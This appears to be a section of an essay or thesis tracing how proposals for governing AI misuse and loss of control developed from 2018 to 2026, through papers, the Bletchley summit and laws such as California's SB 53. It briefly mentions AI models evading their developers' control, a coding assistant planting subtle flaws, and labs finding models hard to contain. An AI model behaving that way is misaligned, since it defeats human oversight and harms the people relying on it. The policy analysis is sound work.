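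The day after the extinction statement, the essay *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the company leaders who signed it believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. If they did not believe this, it was hard to see why extinction by AI was as urgent as an ongoing pandemic or a nuclear war that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made more likely. But a distant danger can still need early work if the remedy takes long to prepare, a point Hendrycks made with the example of pandemics, which few people had thought about before COVID-19.

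The best-known objection appeared in June in Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The journal's editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also complained that this image let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

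Their complaint about who was speaking was fair, because many of the signatories ran or worked for AI companies. Their point about regulation is less consistent with the events of 2023, when the people who warned of catastrophe were asking for audits, licences and even a moratorium. However, a company may ask for strict rules on future systems partly to avoid rules on its present ones.

Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines* that *Nature*, an influential journal, should have considered the consequences of being wrong, because the loss could be immense if its editors persuaded people to ignore a real threat. But how much an error matters also depends on how likely it is, and the critics thought nobody had given a good reason to believe in this threat. Price and Connelly's reply is strongest against the demand to stop discussing the threat altogether, because nobody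 can find out how likely it is without discussion.

Others denied that people had to choose between addressing present and future harms. In August, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) argued that solving current AI problems could also help prevent extinction. Anderljung and colleagues likewise thought that most of their safety standards would suit existing models, and they called for urgent action on current harms. In October, the youth organisation Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute jointly called for three US policies to address both present and future harms.

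Misuse falls partly on each side of this dispute. Fraudsters were already cloning the voices of people's relatives in 2023, which was a present harm by anyone's standard, yet the critics wrote more about discrimination and the environment. Anderljung, Shevlane and their colleagues were most troubled by the possibility that a general-purpose model could help someone kill thousands. This had not happened, and they did not claim that existing models could bring it about. Nature's objection to speculation therefore applies to their proposals as well as to warnings about superintelligence.

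### The answers for 2023

| Text | Misuse the main concern? | General-purpose models? | Mass harm? | Binding or international rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | No | Yes, beyond GPT-4 | Yes | A moratorium if laboratories refuse to pause |
| OpenAI | No | No, superintelligence | Yes | Yes, with international inspections |
| Center for AI Safety | No | Future AI in general | Yes | A global priority, with no particular rules |
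| Shevlane and colleagues | Jointly with misalignment | Yes | Yes | Compulsory audits |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Jointly with accidents | Yes | Yes | Binding national rules, possibly licences |
| Ho and colleagues | Jointly with accidents | Yes | Yes | International standards, perhaps with monitoring |
| Trager and colleagues | Jointly with accidents | Yes | Yes | Both, with trade restrictions |
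| *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* | Jointly with loss of control | Yes, and some narrow ones | Yes | International, but not binding |

None of these texts treats misuse alone as the main danger. Those that emphasise misuse discuss it alongside accidents or loss of control, and propose the same tests and licences to address both.

The 2023 proposals consistently discussed pandemics, chemical weapons and extinction, but the evidence behind these concerns was less uniform. At the time, the case that a general-purpose model could contribute to any of them rested mostly on forecasts, a few early tests and an experiment with a narrow model.

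The proposals differ most in the rules they call for. Trager and colleagues wanted countries that failed to control frontier AI to lose trade. The governments at Bletchley, which would have had to impose that penalty, committed to little beyond research and another meeting.

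## What the 2023 proposals inherited and what they added

Four of the 2023 texts discuss misuse in detail: the papers on model evaluation, frontier regulation, international institutions and the certification of countries. Evidence of their debt to earlier research comes from who wrote them, what they cite and what they recommend, but these prove different things. Someone who also wrote an earlier work must have known it. A citation proves that somebody chose to credit the earlier work. A similar recommendation may only mean that two groups faced the same problem and reached the same answer.

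### Authors and references

| 2023 text | Authors who also wrote the 2018 report | Cites the 2018 report? | Cites the drug-discovery study? | Other earlier works cited include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | Avin, Clark, Dafoe, Farquhar, Garfinkel | Yes | No | *Structured Access*; OpenAI's 2022 account of misuse; Zwetsloot and Dafoe |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Avin, Brundage | No | Yes | OpenAI's GPT-2 report; Shevlane and Dafoe; *Structured Access*; *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* |
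| Ho and colleagues | Brundage, Dafoe | No | Yes | *Structured Access*; Zaidi and Dafoe |
| Trager and colleagues | Ó hÉigeartaigh | Yes | Yes | *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* |

Seven of the 26 people who wrote the 2018 report also wrote at least one of these texts. Anderljung and colleagues thank three more, Rebecca Crootof, Paul Scharre and Helen Toner, for their comments. Researchers who had studied language models also helped write these texts. Jess Whittlestone, who had written about publication norms, was one of the six lead authors on frontier regulation. Toby Shevlane had worked on structured access before turning to model evaluation. Sarah Kreps, who had tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories, helped write the plan for certifying countries.

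The four texts have 51 authors between them, so these seven people were a minority. Anderljung and colleagues counted taking part in a workshop on a draft as a contribution, and warned that an author need not agree with everything in the paper. Brundage and Dafoe had also changed employers. Both were at Oxford in 2018, but by 2023 Brundage worked for OpenAI and Dafoe for Google DeepMind, two of the companies that the new rules would bind. Shared authorship therefore shows that the 2023 groups knew the earlier work, but not that they accepted its conclusions.

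The references show almost the opposite pattern. Three of the four texts cite the drug-discovery study, though none of its four scientists helped write any of them. Every text shares at least one author with the 2018 report, but only two cite it. Brundage, the report's first author, helped write the two that don't.

A missing citation is therefore poor evidence that an earlier work had no influence. Brundage would have known his own report whether or not he cited it. Writers on policy tend to cite the newest evidence for a claim, and by 2023 they could support a warning about propaganda with experiments on GPT-3 instead of a forecast from 2018. People also stop crediting an idea once everyone in their field takes it for granted.

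A citation also does not prove much influence. Shevlane and colleagues cite the 2018 report for the general point that people might deliberately misuse a model's abilities, and Trager and colleagues mention it in a footnote on disinformation and scams. Neither paper credits the report with a particular rule.

Some of the influence probably came through *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which Brundage, Avin and many others published in April 2020. It covered how AI developers could prove their claims about safety, and recommended outside audits, red teaming, shared records of incidents and better measurement of computing power. Ten of its authors had written the 2018 report, and others, including Markus Anderljung, Jade Leung and Yoshua Bengio, would help write the 2023 texts. Three of those four texts cite the 2020 paper.

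The texts about superintelligence have much weaker links to the earlier research. None of the three OpenAI founders who proposed an agency for superintelligence co-wrote the 2018 report. Dario Amodei, who did co-write it, signed the statement on extinction as head of Anthropic.

### From research questions to rules

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues asked whether "central access" services could become a model for security. OpenAI later sold GPT-3 through a similar service, and Brundage and Clark, who had both worked on the report, were at OpenAI by then. But businesses already offered such services, so OpenAI did not need the report to think of the idea.

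Two of the 2023 proposals cite *Structured Access*. Shevlane and colleagues cite it where they call for very strong controls on any model that could cause extreme harm. Their appendix lists what a developer could adjust, including the number of users, the forbidden uses, the tools a model may operate and whether customers may fine-tune it. Ho and colleagues draw on it for a way to let safety researchers study companies' models without being able to copy them.

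Pre-publication risk assessment changed more as it became dangerous-capability evaluation. In 2018 the proposal was for a reader to assess a piece of research, perhaps a paper on hacking, and judge how much of it to publish, whereas by 2023 it was for developers to test what a model could do. The assessment would also come much earlier. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to study smaller models before training a large one, test the large one at intervals during training, and delay or pause the work if the results were alarming. They thought even a model for a company's own staff might need testing, because a coding assistant could plant subtle flaws in the company's software.

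The link between the earlier debate on publication and the 2023 proposals is only partly documented. Anderljung and colleagues cite several works from that debate, and Whittlestone and Shevlane took part in both discussions. But the idea of evaluating models had other sources too. Shevlane and colleagues pointed to safety tests for food, drugs, aircraft and cars, and cited research on auditing algorithms for unfairness. Researchers in both periods also looked to virology, where scientists sometimes make a virus more dangerous to study it. Brundage and colleagues admired the debate about how much of that research to publish. Five years later, Shevlane and colleagues compared such experiments with training a dangerous model on purpose, and thought such a model might need equally strict security.

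The 2023 proposals gave hardware monitoring a new purpose. The database suggested in 2018 was meant to show who had computing power, whereas a compute threshold identifies models that might be dangerous before their training is finished. That use depends on research from 2020, which found that language models improve predictably as developers add computing power. In 2018 a regulator would have had little reason to think that the number of operations used to train a model was related to how dangerous it might be.

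Three contributors to the 2018 report, Brundage, Avin and Haydn Belfield, also helped write a paper on governing AI through computing power, which Ho and colleagues cite as in preparation. Trager and colleagues came closest to the original idea by proposing a register of who owns specialised AI chips, with an identification number for each chip.

By 2023, red teaming had gained a second meaning. Brundage and colleagues used the term as computer security generally does, for attacking an organisation's systems to find their weaknesses. Shevlane and colleagues still wanted this, to prevent model theft, but they also wanted outsiders to test whether the model itself would help an attacker or act against its users. The 2020 report on trustworthy development recommended both red teaming and outside audits, and may plausibly have led from the first meaning to the second.

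Whistleblower protection had a similar history, though it attracted less attention. Brundage and colleagues asked whether other industries' experience with it could help prevent AI misuse. Anderljung and colleagues recommended it as a way for regulators to learn what companies were doing. No citation connects the two, and whistleblower laws are common enough that both groups could easily have thought of the idea independently.

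### What was new

| Work | Misuse the main concern? | General-purpose models? | Mass harm? | Binding or international rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2018 report | Yes | Mostly narrow systems | In part | Discussed, but none proposed |
| Release of GPT-2, 2019 | Yes | Yes, in a weak form | Only as deception on a large scale | No |
| Debate on publication and access, 2019 to 2022 | For some authors | Yes, from 2020 | Mostly deception and fraud | Mostly voluntary rules |
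| Drug-discovery study, 2022 | Yes | No | Yes, but hypothetical | Few new ones |
| The four 2023 texts | Jointly with accidents or misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes, though some would be voluntary at first |

Earlier works had addressed general-purpose models and mass harm, but separately. Nobody expected GPT-2, a general-purpose model, to kill anyone, and the drug-discovery program that could propose poisons was a narrow model. The 2023 texts were the first in this line of research to combine a general-purpose model, mass harm and rules that states would enforce.

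The 2023 proposals were also less exclusively about misuse than the older work. The 2018 report had left out accidents and careless races between competitors. Trager and colleagues made such races one of the main reasons for their plan, because a country might weaken its rules to help its own companies. People who had specialised in misuse were now also writing about accidents and structural risk.

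The role of the state changed most. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues asked when governments might monitor hardware or amend the law. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues described a regulator that could fine a company and perhaps refuse it a licence. The idea of licensing dangerous technology was older, as Wilson had wanted permits for hazardous research ten years earlier. But no one researching AI misuse had designed a licensing system for developers before.

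Trager and colleagues thought world trade law would probably allow countries to refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries, provided that the ban reduced the danger and no milder measure was reasonably available. To show that such pressure works, they cited a rise in the share of countries complying with the international standards on money laundering, from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. The rise is good evidence that countries will change their laws but weaker evidence that the laws succeed, because, as Trager and colleagues acknowledged, the amount of money criminals launder is hard to measure.

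The proposals for international bodies with misuse in their remit were less new. Erdélyi and Goldsmith had already proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization. They concluded that it would work better with binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions, but that governments would not yet agree to this. Trager and colleagues designed a similar body with the same initials, IAIO, but do not cite them. The two groups apparently worked independently, so a resemblance between proposals is not enough to show that one derived from the other.

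The precedents acknowledged in the 2023 papers on international bodies come mostly from outside misuse research. Ho and colleagues cite Nicolas Miailhe's 2018 plan for an expert panel and Zaidi and Dafoe's study of attempts to control the atomic bomb. Trager and colleagues borrow from aviation, shipping and the rules on money laundering. The 2023 proposals therefore combined concerns from misuse research with institutional models developed elsewhere.

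International oversight created a security risk that voluntary restraint had not, because inspectors who examine a dangerous model might copy it or reveal how it works. A government might also send spies as inspectors. Trager and colleagues therefore wanted each country's own regulator to deal with its companies, while the international body examined the regulators. The GPT-2 debate had also been about how much outsiders should see, but it concerned the public rather than inspectors.

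The body described in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* would have dealt with more than misuse. Trager, Kreps and Harack hoped it could reduce harms ranging from biased algorithms to long-term security threats.

Regulating the general-purpose model itself was partly new. OpenAI had treated GPT-2 and GPT-3 as risky in themselves because it could not list their uses, but its rules bound only its own customers. The European Union's 2021 draft AI Act mainly regulated particular uses, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job. Shevlane and colleagues objected that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous even in a use that looked harmless. European governments had begun to adapt by December 2022, when they agreed on a version of the Act with provisions on general-purpose AI. Negotiations on that text had started well before ChatGPT was released.

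People came to expect greater harm because they imagined a different way of causing it. The worst attack Brundage and colleagues considered was on a well-defended weapons site. Anderljung and colleagues feared that a model might help an untrained person make a weapon, which guards at existing sites could not prevent.

### Why the change came in 2023

Only a few measures in the 2023 proposals had no clear precedent. These include computing-power thresholds for individual models and tests for whether a model pursues aims of its own, at least as a condition for releasing commercial products. Most of the rest came from the misuse research or from the regulation of other industries.

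New capabilities explain more, because no single program in 2018 could write propaganda, find software flaws and explain a chemistry paper, and by early 2023 GPT-4 could do all three to some extent. The people closest to the technology had begun to prepare before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Shevlane and colleagues discussed their ideas at two meetings that February, one of them a workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities.

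Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the capabilities of existing models did not by themselves justify the proposals. They were extrapolating from rapid progress, and people could have done the same in 2020, when GPT-3 turned out to be far more capable than GPT-2. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 for more than two years without provoking a comparable wave of proposals for licences or international agencies.

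The audience for this research changed much more abruptly than the technology did. The model behind the first version of ChatGPT was only a modest improvement on those OpenAI already offered to programmers, but the public could now judge it directly. Politicians asked what to do, and researchers who had spent years on such questions had answers ready. The new audience explains the timing of the 2023 proposals better than advances in capabilities do. It also explains why the proposals became bolder, since researchers had little reason to design an inspectorate when no government was interested.

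Brundage and colleagues had forecast part of this. They expected governments and developers to increasingly restrict access to powerful AI as its dual-use nature became obvious, either in response to reports like theirs or "in the aftermath of a significant attack or scandal". In 2023, a popular product drew governments' attention, and no attack on a comparable scale had taken place.

The new audience is only part of the explanation. Most ChatGPT users saw homework, jokes and factual mistakes, none of which pointed to biological weapons. Specialists raised that concern, and they could cite the 2022 study and early tests of GPT-4. The study was particularly useful for persuading people. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) open an article on the international governance of AI with it, and report that the program's models predicted many of its molecules to be orders of magnitude more toxic than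 the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and colleagues had described the same predictions more cautiously, calling the molecules "as or more deadly" than known weapons.

The most likely explanation for the 2023 proposals is that AI systems gained new capabilities and old ideas reached a new audience at nearly the same time. The capabilities mainly explain what people feared, while the audience mainly explains when they spoke up and how much they asked governments to do.

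### What became law

Later laws cover both misuse and loss of control, which is evidence that concern did not move steadily from AGI towards misuse.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, the figure Anderljung and colleagues suggested. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A model could cause this in three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The first is misuse, the third is loss of control, and the second could be either, depending on whether someone ran the model for that purpose.

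The largest developers must publish how they manage these risks. Developers must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and may not punish certain employees who warn of danger. These duties put into law some of the measures Anderljung and colleagues had proposed for keeping regulators informed. But developers do not need a licence, and the fine for a violation is at most $1 million. That is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the top group's $500 million threshold.

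The fixed threshold also became outdated quickly, as Anderljung and colleagues had warned. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were more capable than any before them. California's technology department is to recommend changes to the law's definitions each year from 2027.

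New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. An earlier version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version follows California's law more closely. Lawmakers in both states chose to require disclosure from companies rather than give officials a say in whether a model is released.

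The European Union went further with its AI Act, which since August 2025 has required companies to evaluate and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Companies may show that they comply by following a code of practice, which names four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are almost the same as the four examples that Anderljung and colleagues gave in 2023. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue, a far greater deterrent than California's.

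Outside scrutiny has advanced more slowly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that American and British government institutes jointly tested OpenAI's model o1 in 2024, before its release. The test depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Illinois passed the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

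Two federal plans would go further, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, and the FRONTIER AI Act, which members of Congress introduced in July, both provide for audits twice a year and target catastrophic risks. Under the Great American AI Act, the government would license the auditors, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had considered licensing the developers. The act would also protect auditors from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, and override some state laws. Auditors have less reason to be strict when the companies they audit pay them and people harmed by those companies cannot sue them, so much would depend on how carefully the government chose the auditors.

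No government has created the international body that Trager and colleagues designed, but people continue to propose similar ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would set standards, check that countries meet them and share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear power. In time, countries might let the agency's auditors into their data centres.

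### Control again, in 2026

The proposals of late 2026 give loss of control more prominence than the misuse papers of 2023 did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. These would help against both misuse and loss of control. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. This delay mainly addresses loss of control, since it would give people time to find out whether they can trust the stronger model.

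Later that month Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text, which is what OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to do. Kaplan replied that this would miss much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily manipulate the result.

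These proposals show that emphasis has not moved in only one direction, but they are weaker evidence of a general shift back. They come from the heads of two companies, whereas academics wrote much of the 2023 work on misuse. The companies also had a new reason to think about control, because they had found their strongest models hard to contain in internal tests. Altman and Brockman had hardly changed their position, since they had also focused on superintelligence in 2023.

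Amodei's record is more informative because it covers a longer period. In 2016 he was first author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known paper on accidents in machine learning. Two years later he co-wrote the report on malicious use, which cited that paper as an example of research on unintended harm, a subject the report left aside. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he has returned to control, and he wants governments to be able to stop AI models, including Anthropic's own.
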